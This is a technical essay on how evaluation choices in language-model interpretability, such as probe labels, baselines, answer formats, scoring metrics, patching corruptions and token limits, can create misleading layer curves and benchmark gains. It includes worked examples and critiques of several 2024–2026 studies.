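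These counts give a rough estimate of how much wrong yes-or-no labels lower a probe's measured AUC. The model scored 29% on WebQuestions and 42% on TriviaQA. If the hand-checked answers are typical, $\alpha$ is about 0.10 and $\beta$ about 0.15 on WebQuestions, while on TriviaQA $\alpha$ is near zero and $\beta$ is 0.03. A true AUC of 0.90 would then be measured as 0.80 on WebQuestions and 0.89 on TriviaQA. An experimenter comparing the two curves might conclude that the model represents its own knowledge more clearly on trivia questions, when the difference comes from the matching rule.

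Teplica and colleagues used their probe to test whether the same parts of a model produce its answers and its confidence. They switched off one attention or MLP component at a time and compared the change in accuracy with the change in the probe's output. The two changes were correlated more than chance would explain in 36 of 38 combinations of model and dataset. The matching rule could contribute to this correlation, since switching off a component may change the format of the answers. However, they found a similar and often stronger correlation in a patching experiment that used the probability of the correct first token, so the result does not depend on grading written answers.

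### When the errors follow a surface feature

Eleven of the fourteen grading errors on WebQuestions involved format, which activations may encode. Such errors break the assumption behind the AUC formula.

For example, a grading rule can mislabel a correct answer because it is long. Many experiments grade free-text answers with ROUGE, a family of measures based on word overlap with a reference answer. If the reference has two words and the reply contains only those two words, the overlap score (the F-score of precision and recall) is 1. If a twenty-word reply contains both, precision falls to 0.1 and the score to 0.18. A cut-off of, say, 0.3 would label the short reply right and the long one wrong, although both give the correct answer.

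In an invented example, half of a model's answers are long, and 70% of answers of either length are right. The scorer accepts 98% of right answers when they are short but only 70% when they are long, and it accepts no wrong answers. It therefore marks 68.6% of the short answers correct and 49% of the long ones. A probe that detects only length, and does so perfectly, gets an AUC of 0.60 against these marks and 0.50 against the truth. In a sweep across layers, its curve would rise towards 0.60 where length is easy to read and fall back where it is not, even though the curve is meant to show where the model represents whether its answer is right.

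A question that starts with "why" usually gets a longer answer than one that starts with "who", so the probe can get information about answer length from the question, even though it reads activations from before the answer begins.

*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) makes this argument for methods that estimate a model's uncertainty. If the method and the correctness score both depend on the same feature, the AUC shifts systematically and can favour some methods over others. The paper has evidence of this for length, which it describes as the most severe case. It also suggests that vocabulary and writing style might have the same effect, which would be harder to notice, when a language model does the grading. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scores hallucination detectors, which try to spot made-up answers, against both ROUGE labels and a model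 judge's labels on three question sets. It also documents consistent length patterns in HaluEval, a dataset of hallucinated answers. Agreement between two scorers would be some reassurance unless both score short answers higher.

Errors that depend on the item are not always this harmful. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of such errors, ranking items by their probability of being labeled positive gives the same order under the faulty labels as under the true ones. This is plausible when a scorer mostly misjudges borderline answers. It is less plausible when a scorer rejects long answers, because that lowers the ranking of clearly correct answers as well as doubtful ones.

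A surface cue can also lower a probe's curve. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) trained models on data in which a person's surname predicted some attribute, and varied how strongly it did so. When asked about people absent from the training data, models trained on a strong link tended to give the attribute associated with the surname. Hallucination detectors, including linear probes, got steadily worse as the link became stronger. In such a case, a low curve may reflect a shortcut the model learned from its training data, even if the labels are correct.

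### A perfect probe at the embedding layer

Even when every label is correct, a probe's layer curve may not reflect the model's processing. Leung (2026), in *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, demonstrates this with the 26-layer Gemma 3 1B. The first probe had to tell positive adjectives from negative ones in fixed sentence templates, with 144 training prompts and 48 test prompts. No test adjective appeared in training. Accuracy was 100% at layer 0, the input embedding, before any attention or MLP had run. It stayed there through most of the model and fell to about 96–98% in the deepest layers.

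The probe could classify adjectives it hadn't been trained on because words with similar meanings have similar embedding vectors. The vector for "glorious", a new word, is close to the one for "wonderful". The two classes were therefore separable without any computation by the model.

For the second probe, Leung chose a label that no single word gives away. "Wonderful" and "not terrible" count as positive, "terrible" and "not wonderful" as negative. A linear probe on averaged embeddings adds up one contribution from the adjective and one from the negation. Write $a_+$ and $a_-$ for the contributions of a positive and a negative adjective, and $n_0$ and $n_1$ for the absence and presence of "not", with the threshold at zero. A perfect probe would need

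$$a_+ + n_0 > 0, \quad a_- + n_1 > 0, \quad a_- + n_0 < 0, \quad a_+ + n_1 < 0.$$

Adding the first two inequalities gives $a_+ + a_- + n_0 + n_1 > 0$, and adding the last two gives $a_+ + a_- + n_0 + n_1 < 0$, so all four cannot hold. In a balanced set, neither the adjective nor the negation predicts the label by itself, so a fitted probe scores at chance. At layer 0, accuracy was 50.0%. Over the next seven layers it was 59%, 64%, 56%, 73%, 88%, 97% and 98%, and it reached 100% by layer 8.

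The rise from chance to 100% is far too large to be noise. But with 64 test prompts, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about six points, so the small bump at layer 2 and the dip at layer 3 are within the noise. Leung claims only that this kind of probe can read the combined meaning by layer 8, not that the model computes negation there.

### What baselines and controls can rule out

A high score at layer 0 rules out the claim that the model had to build the property, at least on that set of prompts. A low score is weaker evidence than it seems, particularly if the probe reads a single position. When every prompt ends in the same token, such as a colon, the layer-0 vector there is identical for all prompts and the probe must be at chance. Attention then carries information from the rest of the prompt to that position, and accuracy rises. Even the presence of a particular word could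 seem to "emerge" at layer 3 in this way. Leung averaged over all positions, which avoids the problem. (A comparison with a randomly initialised model addresses a related question, how much a stack of layers provides without any training.)

A text-only baseline fills part of this gap. It is a classifier trained on features of the text, such as word counts, length or question type, without the activations. If it does as well as the probe, the probe's accuracy is no evidence of anything beyond those features. Such a baseline would be useful for the arithmetic tests in Teplica and colleagues, which used an equal mix of addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. On three-digit problems, Llama 3 8B Instruct was right 79% of the time, and the probe predicted its correctness with a balanced accuracy of 98%. On four-digit problems, the figures were 74% and 97%. A model that failed every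 multiplication and nothing else would be right 75% of the time, and the multiplication sign alone would predict its mistakes perfectly. It is only a guess that something like this happened, but a baseline given only the operator would test it.

A text-only baseline tests only the features it is given. Word counts are useless for Leung's negation task, though a simple rule that looks up the adjective and reverses its meaning after "not" would solve it. Even when a baseline succeeds, that does not prove that the probe relies on the same cue. An experimenter can check this by removing the suspected cue from the prompts, or by balancing the test set so that the cue no longer predicts the label.

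Sometimes the labels come from text that the model is also given. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) tested a medical model that answers questions about chest X-rays, using labels that an earlier project had extracted from the radiologists' reports. When the prompt included the report, replacing the image with another one changed only 4.3% of the model's answers, compared with 20.9% without the report. A score against those labels partly measures whether the model can read the report, and so would the score of a probe trained on them.

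A flexible probe may also learn a mapping of its own instead of reading one off the activations. John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to address this problem. Each word gets a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. High accuracy with low selectivity suggests that the probe is powerful enough to learn almost anything.

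Many experimenters, including Leung, use a simpler control that shuffles the labels across examples. This works well for finding errors in the pipeline but reveals little about memorisation. No probe can predict the shuffled labels of new test items, so the control should score about 50% whether the probe is simple or powerful. Neither control detects surface cues. Leung's sentiment probe passed with a selectivity of up to 0.73, although it relied on the input words.

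The selectivity at layer 3 is higher than 0.50, the value for a perfect probe with a control at chance, so the control must have scored only about 27% there. The probe was at or near its ceiling at that layer and the layers around it. The peak in the selectivity curve therefore came from an unusually bad control run, and averaging over many shuffles would probably remove it.

When classes are imbalanced, a probe's accuracy should be compared with the majority-class floor, which is the accuracy of always predicting the more common label. In Teplica and colleagues' experiments, Gemma 2 9B answered 91% of one set of exam questions correctly, so always predicting success would be 91% accurate. Their probe's balanced accuracy was 58%, not far above the 50% that constant guessing gets. Plain accuracy can also make a useful predictor look useless. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues' X-ray model was right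 on 64.8% of questions, well below the floor of 79.6%, but its balanced accuracy was 71.7%. Beating the floor rules out only constant prediction. In the arithmetic example, a probe that detects only the operator would easily beat the floor.

### A theory of how strong the cue has to be

*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) combines several of these effects in one model. It studies probes that test for social bias by predicting a demographic group, such as gender, from activations. Most such tests use sentences that all name the group, as in "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor". Across six models and four kinds of bias, all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000 on such sentences.

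In ordinary text only some sentences contain such a marker. Let $m$ be the share that do, and let $d$ be the distance between the two groups' activations, in units of their spread. Hai and Li assume that marked sentences form two bell-shaped clusters, that unmarked ones lie halfway between them, and that the labels of unmarked sentences are random. The best possible AUC is then

$$A_{\max}(m) = m^2\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{\sqrt2}\right) + 2m(1-m)\,\Phi\!\left(\tfrac{d}{2\sqrt2}\right) + \tfrac{(1-m)^2}{2},$$

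where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The three terms correspond to pairs in which both sentences, one sentence or neither has a marker. In the models $d$ was at least 8, which makes both $\Phi$ values practically 1. With $m = 0.3$ the maximum is 0.755, and the measured AUCs were between 0.67 and 0.73, somewhat below it because real probes learn from limited data.

The result differs from that of ordinary label noise. If 70% of the labels were random on sentences spread evenly over the two clusters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ would both be 0.35 and a perfect probe's score would fall to 0.65. Here the unmarked sentences lie between the clusters, so the probe still tends to rank a marked sentence correctly against an unmarked one. The simple formula no longer applies because the activations indicate which labels are unreliable.

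Hai and Li also probed every layer of GPT-2 Small and BERT-base. When every sentence had a marker, the AUC was about 1 at every layer, so the curve was too flat to interpret. With markers in 30% of sentences, the last layer was never the best, and layer 1 or 2 was the best in five of eight combinations of model and bias. They attribute this to the evidence being particular words, which early layers represent most directly. An early peak of this sort shows where words are easy to read, but it is little evidence of where a model forms a biased judgement.

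In another experiment, they deliberately introduced a cue by selecting training sentences so that gender correlated with whether the sentence was about a profession or a character trait. They then tested on balanced data. When the correlation was strong, the AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615. The points in between were noisy because each came from a single draw, so only the overall drop is informative. When all sentences had markers, scores were too close to the maximum to show the effect.

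### How much a probe's AUC varies by chance

If a probe's scores have no relation to the labels, the AUC on a separate test set still scatters around 0.5. With $n_+$ positive and $n_-$ negative items, and no ties, the textbook standard deviation is

$$\sigma_0 = \sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}.$$

In the invented running example, 140 of the 200 questions are marked right and 60 are marked wrong, which gives a $\sigma_0$ of 0.045. A useless probe of correctness would therefore score above 0.573 about one time in twenty.

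Most probing experiments use cross-validation instead of a separate test set. They divide the data into, for example, five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and rotate until every item has a score. Each item's score then depends on the labels of other items, which the textbook formula for the AUC's standard deviation does not account for. To measure the effect, Hai and Li ran their whole procedure on pure noise, up to 1,000 times per setting. The standard deviation was 1.17 to 1.31 times the textbook value, and a test that should give 5% false positives gave 6.7% to 11%. Repeating the cross-validation with five random splits and treating the results as independent raised the false positive rate to between 22% and 32%, because all five splits use the same items.

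Their remedy is to multiply $\sigma_0$ by 1.4, which reduced false positives to between 1.7% and 4.1%. In the running example, this would raise the one-in-twenty threshold from 0.573 to 0.603. The factor comes from their set-up and may not fit others. In one deliberately flawed setting with duplicate sentences, the standard deviation was 1.92 times the textbook value, and even the corrected test gave 12% false positives. Shuffling the labels and rerunning the entire procedure many times gives a suitable figure for any particular experiment, provided the shuffle accounts for groups of related items. If there is enough data, it is simpler still to use a single held-out test set, for which the formula is exact.

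A score near 0.5 can also come from a test that is too small. Hai and Li calculate that with 300 sentences and well-separated groups, markers must appear in at least 5% to 6% of the text for even the best probe to have a 50% chance of detecting them. Below that, a flat curve at chance doesn't show whether the model encodes the property.

These thresholds apply to the distance from chance at one layer chosen in advance, not to the gap between two layers. Picking the best of many layers needs a further correction. Probes at neighbouring layers use the same items and similar activations, so their chance errors tend to rise and fall together. The difference between neighbours can therefore vary less than $\sigma_0$ suggests, and a run of several layers above 0.5 may reflect little more than one chance error shared across them.

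## How can the answer format create a peak at one layer?

A model that has to answer with "yes", a letter or a single token must convert its result into that form. An intervention at some layers may affect only this conversion. The change in score is then an answer-format artefact, which can appear even if the labels and scoring are correct.

### A shift towards "yes"

In a hypothetical test, a model answers 400 questions, half with the correct answer "yes" and half with the correct answer "no". The hit rate $H$ is the share of the "yes" questions that it answers with "yes", and the false-alarm rate $F$ is the share of the "no" questions that it answers with "yes". Without an intervention, $H = 0.60$ and $F = 0.10$. With a patch at layer 18, $H = 0.85$ and $F = 0.315$. A curve of the hit rate alone would have a 25-point peak at layer 18.

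Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, separates the ability to tell two cases apart from the readiness to say "yes". It assumes that each question produces some amount of evidence for "yes", with a higher average in the first group, and that the model answers "yes" when the evidence passes a threshold. If both groups follow normal curves with the same spread, the distance between their averages, in units of that spread, is

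$$d' = z(H) - z(F),$$

where $z$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The baseline gives $0.25 + 1.28 = 1.53$ and the patched run gives $1.04 + 0.48 = 1.52$. The patch therefore left the model's ability to tell the groups apart where it was, at about 1.5, and only lowered the threshold. The criterion $c = -\tfrac12[z(H)+z(F)]$ gives the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between the two averages. It went from 0.51 to −0.28, and a negative value means a leaning towards "yes".

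Plain accuracy rises only from 75% to 77% if the two groups are equally large, so it hides most of this shift. If 80% of the questions had "yes" as the right answer, the same patch would raise accuracy from 66% to 82%.

Subtracting $F$ from $H$ does not remove the effect of the threshold. For a fixed $d'$ of 1.5, $H - F$ is 0.19 when $F$ is 0.01, reaches its maximum of 0.55 when the threshold is at the midpoint, and falls to 0.10 when $F$ is 0.90. A curve of $H - F$ can therefore peak at the layer where an intervention happens to lower a model's high threshold to near the midpoint.

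### Concept injection and its control trials

Tests of introspection in language models have a harder version of this problem. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) adds a vector for a concept such as "bread" to a model's activations, then asks the model whether it detects an injected thought and what the thought is about. The score is the rate of correct identifications minus the rate of false positives on trials without an injection. At the best layer and injection strength for each model, Anthropic's production Claude models had essentially no false positives, and Opus 4 and 4.1 had the most true positives. Some "helpful-only" variants, which are trained to minimise refusals, had many false positives.

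These control trials measure how often a model reports an injected thought when nothing was injected. A trial without an injection is the same whichever layer the experimenter is studying, so a layer sweep has a single $F$ for the whole curve. If injecting at layer 40 makes the model more likely to say "yes" to any question, $H$ rises at that layer while $F$ does not change, and both $H - F$ and $d'$ peak there. Requiring the model to name the concept makes such a peak less likely but does not rule it out, because a "bread" vector also makes the model more likely to write "bread" for reasons unrelated to detection.

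A better control is to ask an unrelated question under the same injection at the same layer. *Introspection or entropy?* tests open models this way, comparing the shift towards "yes" on the introspection question with the shift on factual questions unrelated to the injected concept. It concludes that current open models do not meet its conditions for distinguishing introspection from a mere reaction to the disturbance.

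*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion using a similar control. It asked Llama-3.1-8B whether 1+1=3 under injections at layers 3, 6 and 9 and at four strengths, and measured the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". This difference averaged −0.006 ± 0.033 and had a correlation of 0.999 with the same difference on the detection question. The paper takes these figures to rule out a general bias towards "yes".

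If anything, the correlation suggests the opposite. The settings that raised "yes" on the detection question also raised it on the arithmetic question, almost exactly in proportion, as they would under a general shift toward "yes". The near-zero average is also hard to interpret. Taken literally, it means the model gave "Yes" and "No" about equal probability as answers to whether 1+1=3, which an undisturbed model should not do. The conclusion may still be right. If 0.033 is the spread between settings, the control signal barely moved, and such a small shift could not explain a large detection signal. The argument therefore depends on the size of both signals at each layer and strength, which a correlation does not measure.

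An injection can also raise the probability of "yes" by moving the probabilities of both answers toward 50%. Suppose a model answers "no" to a question, with log-odds of −4 for "yes", or a probability of 1.8%. Adding 2 to the log-odds and halving them both give −2, or 12%, so the result on such a question doesn't show which change occurred. If the model instead answers "yes" with log-odds of +4, adding 2 raises the probability from 98.2% to 99.8%, while halving lowers it to 88%. Control questions should therefore include some whose correct answer is "yes".

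*Latent Introspection* (2026) contains a result that might reflect flattening. It injected concepts into layers 26–53 of Llama-3.3-70B under 24 different prompts. With no added document, detection accuracy under one of these prompts was 75.2%. With a document in favour of introspection, it fell to 37.9%, largely because the false-positive rate rose to 97%. If half of the trials had no injection, the hit rate must have been about 73%, well below the false-positive rate. The injection would then have made the model less likely to answer "yes", as expected if it weakened a preference for "yes" that the document had already pushed close to certainty.

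The same experiments measured the mutual information between the injected concept and the concept the model named, which is how much can be learned about the first from the second. A shift towards "yes" cannot raise this measure. It reached at most 0.92 bits, at layer 78 of 80, and stayed below 0.6 bits in most conditions. Its correlation with detection across conditions was 0.23, which is not significant, but 24 conditions are too few to rule out a moderate correlation.

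*LLM Introspection* (Shiller, 2026) reviewed a year of such results and reran the existing set-ups on a wide range of models. It calls the results "fairly messy" and finds that other factors can account for much of the apparent introspection in open-weight models. It leaves open whether the leading companies' own models differ. It also considers the models' habit of denying that they have mental states. This habit biases them towards answering "no", so an injection that weakened it would raise the hit rate even if the model detected nothing.

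### Error detection

*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026) uses $d'$ for a yes/no task that includes both questions the model answered correctly and questions it answered incorrectly. Gemma 3 27B answered about 7,200 trivia questions, then saw each of its answers again and judged it correct ("Y") or not ("N"). It judged 98% of its right answers correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones, which gives a $d'$ of 1.67 and a $c$ of −1.34.

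Accuracy is a poor measure of this behaviour. The model's first answers were right 75.5% of the time, so always replying "Y" would give 75.5% correct verdicts, while the model's actual verdicts were about 82% correct. Moving the threshold to the midpoint without changing $d'$ would lower accuracy to about 80%. An intervention that did this would help the model catch many more of its errors, but the accuracy curve would dip slightly.

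The value of $c$ can also mislead. When the model judged wrong answers that it had not written itself, $d'$ was 2.57 and $c$ was −0.78 for plausible answers, and $d'$ was 5.08 and $c$ was −0.14 for unrelated ones. Kumaran and colleagues describe this change in $c$ as a weaker bias. But calculating from $d'$ and $c$ shows that the model still accepted about 98% and over 99% of right answers, much as before, and accepted fewer wrong ones, about 31% and 1%. It may have used nearly the same threshold throughout. $c$ measures the threshold from a midpoint that moves when wrong answers are easier to recognize, so a change in $c$ is ambiguous unless the paper also gives $H$ and $F$.

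Kumaran and colleagues corrupted the information about the answer and found that patching in activations from the newline just after the answer was enough to rescue error detection. Scoring such a patch by $d'$ guards against crediting one that only makes "N" more likely, which would catch more errors but also reject more right answers. With hit rates this high, though, $d'$ is sensitive to a few items. On a set with 200 right answers, two changed verdicts can lower $H$ from 98.5% to 97.5%, which lowers $d'$ by 0.21.

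### Choosing an answer and producing its letter

A multiple-choice question with lettered options requires the model to select an option and then give its letter. Let $a$ be the share of questions on which the model selects the right option and $b$ the share on which it links its selection to the right letter. If the link fails independently of the selection, and each failure produces a random letter out of four, the accuracy is

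$$q = ab + \frac{1-b}{4}.$$

For $a = 0.70$ and $b = 0.80$, accuracy is 61%. An intervention that raises $b$ to 0.90 gives 65.5%, and one that lowers it to 0.60 gives 52%. The layer curve would have a 4.5-point peak and a 9-point dip, even though the model selects the right option equally often at every layer.

In *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024), Sarah Wiegreffe and co-authors studied the two steps by patching activations between prompts that posed the same question but gave the right answer a different letter. Suppose "yellow" is option A in one prompt and option B in another, and we copy the residual stream at the last position from the second prompt into the first. If the stream carries only the choice of "yellow", the model should still answer A, the letter for yellow in the prompt it is reading. If the stream already carries the letter, the model should answer B. The layer where the output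 switches to B is therefore where the model settles the letter, or the option's place in the list. It may have chosen "yellow" at an earlier layer.

Wiegreffe and co-authors traced the prediction of a particular letter to a few middle layers, mainly to the attention in those layers. Later layers then increased that letter's probability. Models also differed in how they handled unusual letters used in place of A to D. These findings matter for the logit lens because a model may have chosen an option at a layer where the lens does not yet rank that option's letter first.

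Their synthetic task separated trouble with the format from missing knowledge. The prompt states a fact, such as the colour of corn, and then asks for it in multiple-choice form. If a model fails, the format must be the obstacle, because the answer is in the prompt. A model that succeeds on this task but fails on an exam question probably lacks the knowledge the question requires.

*When Models Decide and When They Bind* later based its two-stage account on the same distinction. Reordering the options is a simple way to test whether an effect follows the content or the letter.

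### Ratings and verdicts from the same model

The split between content and format also appears in tasks without lettered options. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) gave five open models the same items as 1–5 ratings and as classifications. In one case, Gemma-3-12B rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked to classify them as similar or not. These answers need not conflict, since 3 is the middle of the scale. The stronger evidence comes from interventions.

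For each task, they identified the connections between attention heads and MLPs that mattered most to the rating and those that mattered most to the classification. They call the shared connections the Latent Evaluator and the rest the Task Formatters. Of the 17 heads they analysed in Gemma-3-12B on a grammar task, three served both formats, nine served only the rating and five served only the classification.

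The paper places the overlap in the middle to late layers and the formatters at the end. In Gemma-3-12B, however, the three shared heads are in the last three of the model's 48 layers (45, 46 and 47, counting from zero). A layer sweep of this model could hardly separate judgement from formatting by depth, at least for the attention heads.

They then copied the Latent Evaluator's activations from a prompt with a five-star rating into a classification prompt that the model would otherwise have given the negative answer. If these activations carry the judgement in a form that both formats can use, the answer should flip. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the answer flipped.

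| Task | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | 100.0* | 91.7* | 25.0* | 14.9 | 0.0 |
| Similarity | 100.0 | 5.1 | – | 50.0 | 96.8 |
| Inference (three labels) | 99.1 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 | 0.7 |
| Preference | 100.0 | 41.2 | 22.2* | 7.7* | 5.3* |
| Review sentiment | 66.4 | 31.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 |

*An asterisk marks results from 26 or fewer pairs.*

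The account works very well for Qwen2.5-7B and much less well elsewhere. Feldhus and colleagues attribute most of the failures to the formatters. On the inference task, for example, the output stage of Gemma-3-27B spreads its probability over three labels, so the injected signal may be too weak to make any one of them the most probable. They acknowledge that the Latent Evaluator's activations might instead be specific to the rating format in those cases. A failed transfer alone is consistent with either explanation.

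A general push towards "yes" could also have caused the successful flips, since all of them go from a negative answer to a positive one. Copying activations from a one-star prompt and checking whether "Yes" turns into "No" would help to tell the two causes apart.

In Gemma-3-27B, the same kind of transfer flipped 96.8% of verdicts on the similarity task and 0.7% on the inference task. Whatever explains this difference, a layer sweep scored by flipped verdicts could produce a tall peak on one task and a flat line on the other, and the flat line would not show that the patched layers carry no judgement.

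### First-token scores

First-token scoring records the most probable permitted label, even if the model would start its reply with a different token. Suppose a model would write "The answer is B", and its first-token probabilities are 90% for "The", 4% for "A" and 3% for "B". The recorded answer is A. A patch that moves 1.5 percentage points from "A" to "B" changes the recorded answer to B, although the written answer was already B.

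In 2024, Xinpeng Wang and colleagues found that the first-token choice and the written answer disagreed more than 60% of the time for some instruction-tuned models. The rate for current models may be quite different. In a sweep, it can also vary between layers, because an intervention may change how the model opens its replies. The total probability of the permitted labels at each layer gives a rough indication of the risk of such a mismatch. If that total is 98% at most layers but 7% at the peak, the curve compares answers at most layers with improbable openings at the peak.

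This also affects *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, which scores its nine labels this way. The rule always produces an answer, even when an injection has left the model unable to write a sensible reply.

Numbers cause a different problem, because one number can take several tokens. Gemma and Qwen models split numbers into single digits, so if the question is 47 + 38, the first token of the answer, 85, is "8". A first-token score therefore gives full credit to a model that is about to write 87. A curve of this score measures only the tens digit, which depends on the carry. If the experimenter uses 87 as the wrong answer for a logit difference, the difference is zero at every layer because both answers begin with the same token.

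Llama 3 models keep up to three digits in one token, so 85 is a single token. If the experimenter plots them beside models that give each digit its own token, the Llama curve shows the whole answer and the other curve shows only the first digit. A digit-by-digit model that is good at carries but poor at final digits could then seem to finish its arithmetic several layers earlier than it does.

Scoring the whole written answer avoids these mismatches, but it requires a parser and a token limit high enough that the answer isn't cut off before the number appears.

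### The choice of metric

The choice of measure can change the shape of the curve even when the right token is scored. In this invented example, a patch raises the average logit difference by two per layer. Only the correct token and one wrong token have appreciable probability, and the logit differences for individual questions vary around the average with a standard deviation of 1. The third column gives the probability of the correct token for a question whose logit difference equals the average.

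| Layer | Average logit difference | Probability of the correct token | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −6 | 0.2% | 0% |
| 11 | −4 | 1.8% | 0% |
| 12 | −2 | 11.9% | 2% |
| 13 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 14 | 2 | 88.1% | 98% |
| 15 | 4 | 98.2% | 100% |
| 16 | 6 | 99.8% | 100% |

The logit difference rises linearly across layers, but accuracy is flat except between layers 12 and 14, where it climbs from 2% to 98%. An experimenter who plots only accuracy might therefore report a boundary between two stages at layer 13. The jump comes from the scoring rule, which marks a question correct as soon as the right answer's logit is the higher of the two. If the logit difference varied more between questions, they would cross that threshold over a wider range of layers and accuracy would climb more gradually, even if each layer's average contribution stayed the same.

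The metrics can also peak at different layers. Suppose two questions have logit differences of −6 and −0.5. A patch at layer 8 raises the first to −2 and doesn't change the second, while a patch at layer 20 raises both by 1. The average logit difference rises by 2 at layer 8 and by 1 at layer 20. The average probability of the correct token rises by about 6 points at layer 8 and 12 at layer 20. Accuracy doesn't change at layer 8 but rises from 0% to 50% at layer 20, because the second question's logit difference goes from −0.5 to 0.5.

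Feldhus and colleagues found the same gap when they copied activations from a classification prompt into a rating prompt. They measured the expected rating, which is the average of 1 to 5 weighted by each rating's probability. It rose on a majority of pairs for most combinations of model and task, but the most probable rating rarely changed. For instance, if the probabilities of 3, 4 and 5 go from 60%, 30% and 10% to 45%, 35% and 20%, the expected rating rises from 3.5 to 3.75 while the model still answers 3. A curve of expected ratings could peak at such a layer, while a curve of the model's answers would be flat.

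A probability near zero can't fall much further, so an experiment that measures probability can easily miss a component that works against the right answer. After corruption, a correct token with a logit difference of −3 has a probability of 4.7%. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability by 22 percentage points, but one that subtracts 2 lowers it by only 4. Zhang and Nanda recommended the logit difference in 2023 partly for this reason.

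The logit difference also has a weakness, because it compares only two tokens. If "Paris" keeps a logit of 10 and "Rome" falls from 13 to 9, the difference goes from −3 to 1 and looks like a recovery. But if "located" has a logit of 15 throughout, the model writes "located" in both cases and the probability of "Paris" barely rises.

### The choice of corruption

A patching curve also depends on what the corrupted prompt is missing. That may be why Zhang and Nanda's peak near layer 16 was clear with random noise but hardly visible with swapped subjects.

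The two methods measure the recovery of different information. Adding noise to the tokens of "The Eiffel Tower" can remove almost everything about the subject, including that it is a landmark in a European city, and restoring any of this counts towards a patch's measured effect. Swapping in the Colosseum keeps what the two landmarks have in common, so only restoring what separates Paris from Rome counts. A layer that mostly helps identify the subject as a landmark could therefore show a large effect under noise and none after a swap.

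Noise can also produce vectors unlike any that occurred in training. Zhang and Nanda warned that this may disrupt the model's normal mechanisms, and they generally preferred swaps. They also found that patching several neighbouring layers together gave a more pronounced peak than summing the effects of patching each layer alone. The peak near layer 16 came from windows of five layers, so it does not single out layer 16.

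The swap still has to change the right answer. If another Paris landmark replaces the Eiffel Tower, the right answer is the same in both runs, so the denominator of the normalised recovery is close to zero and the curve is mostly noise. In a yes/no task, the direction of the swap matters as well. If the answer is "yes" for every clean prompt and "no" for every corrupted one, a patch that merely favours "yes" counts as a recovery on every pair. Feldhus and colleagues guard against the equivalent problem with ratings when they trace their circuits by balancing the pairs, so that the clean prompt has the higher rating in half of them and the corrupted prompt has it in the other half.

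## What happened to layer-duplication gains when they were measured again?

Ng (2026), in *LLM Neuroanatomy*, described how he topped a public leaderboard of open models in mid-2024 with a version of Qwen2-72B that ran seven of its middle layers twice, without changing any weights. Two further experiments on layer duplication appeared in March 2026, a developer's test of Qwen3.5-9B and Ng's own search on Qwen3.5-27B. In both, the gains in reasoning or mathematics were much smaller when measured a second time. Both experiments are self-published and have not been peer reviewed.

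### A token limit that favoured short replies

Qwen3.5-9B has 32 layers. The developer repeated four neighbouring layers at a time and tested each modified model on writing code, reasoning, and resistance to hallucination (for example, whether it noticed that a function in the question did not exist). Repeating layers 0–3 seemed to improve the model greatly. Its code score rose from 7% to 79% and its reasoning score from 29% to 88%.

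The test cut replies off after 512 to 1,024 tokens. Qwen3.5-9B normally writes out its thinking before it answers, and it often reached the limit first. The scorer gave these empty replies zero. With layers 0–3 repeated, the model skipped the visible thinking and answered in 50 to 200 tokens. The developer then reran the test with a limit of 4,096 tokens.

| Token limit | Repeated layers | Code | Hallucination resistance | Reasoning | Overall |
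|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512–1,024 | none | 7% | 54% | 29% | – |
| 512–1,024 | 0–3 | 79% | 96% | 88% | – |
| 4,096 | none | 80% | 40% | 100% | 73.3% |
| 4,096 | 0–3 | 60% | 80% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 4,096 | 4–7 | 80% | 60% | 80% | 73.3% |
| 4,096 | 8–11 | 0% | 40% | 80% | 40.0% |
| 4,096 | 12–15 | 0% | 60% | 80% | 46.7% |
| 4,096 | 16–19 | 0% | 40% | 100% | 46.7% |
| 4,096 | 20–23 | 60% | 60% | 100% | 73.3% |

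All 21 category scores in the rerun are multiples of 20%, which implies five questions per category. The unmodified model therefore got 11 of 15 questions right. The model with layers 0–3 repeated got 12, answering two more hallucination questions and one fewer code question correctly, so the remaining gain of 6.7 points amounts to one question.

If $c$ is the share of replies that finish within the limit and $a$ is the accuracy among those replies, a scorer that gives empty replies zero reports

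$$q = c\,a.$$

Suppose two models both have $a = 0.80$, but one finishes 10% of its replies and the other 95%. Their scores are 8% and 76%, close to the first code result. A better parser would not help, because the cut-off replies contain no answer to read. Scoring only the finished replies would also be unfair, since a model that rarely finishes probably finishes the easier questions.

The token limit was almost certainly the main cause of the first result, given the empty replies and the unmodified model's rise from 29% to 100% on reasoning. But it does not explain every difference between the two runs. The model with layers 0–3 repeated was never near the limit, yet its code score fell from 79% to 60%. The questions or the scoring must also have changed, because five right-or-wrong questions cannot produce a score of 7%.

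Repeating layers 0–3 stopped the model from thinking visibly, but there is little sign that it changed what the model knew. On ten further prompts designed to trip it up, the model gave the same right answers and made the same mistakes with or without the repeated layers. Ten prompts is a small sample, though, and two models that differed on a quarter of such prompts would still agree on all ten about 6% of the time.

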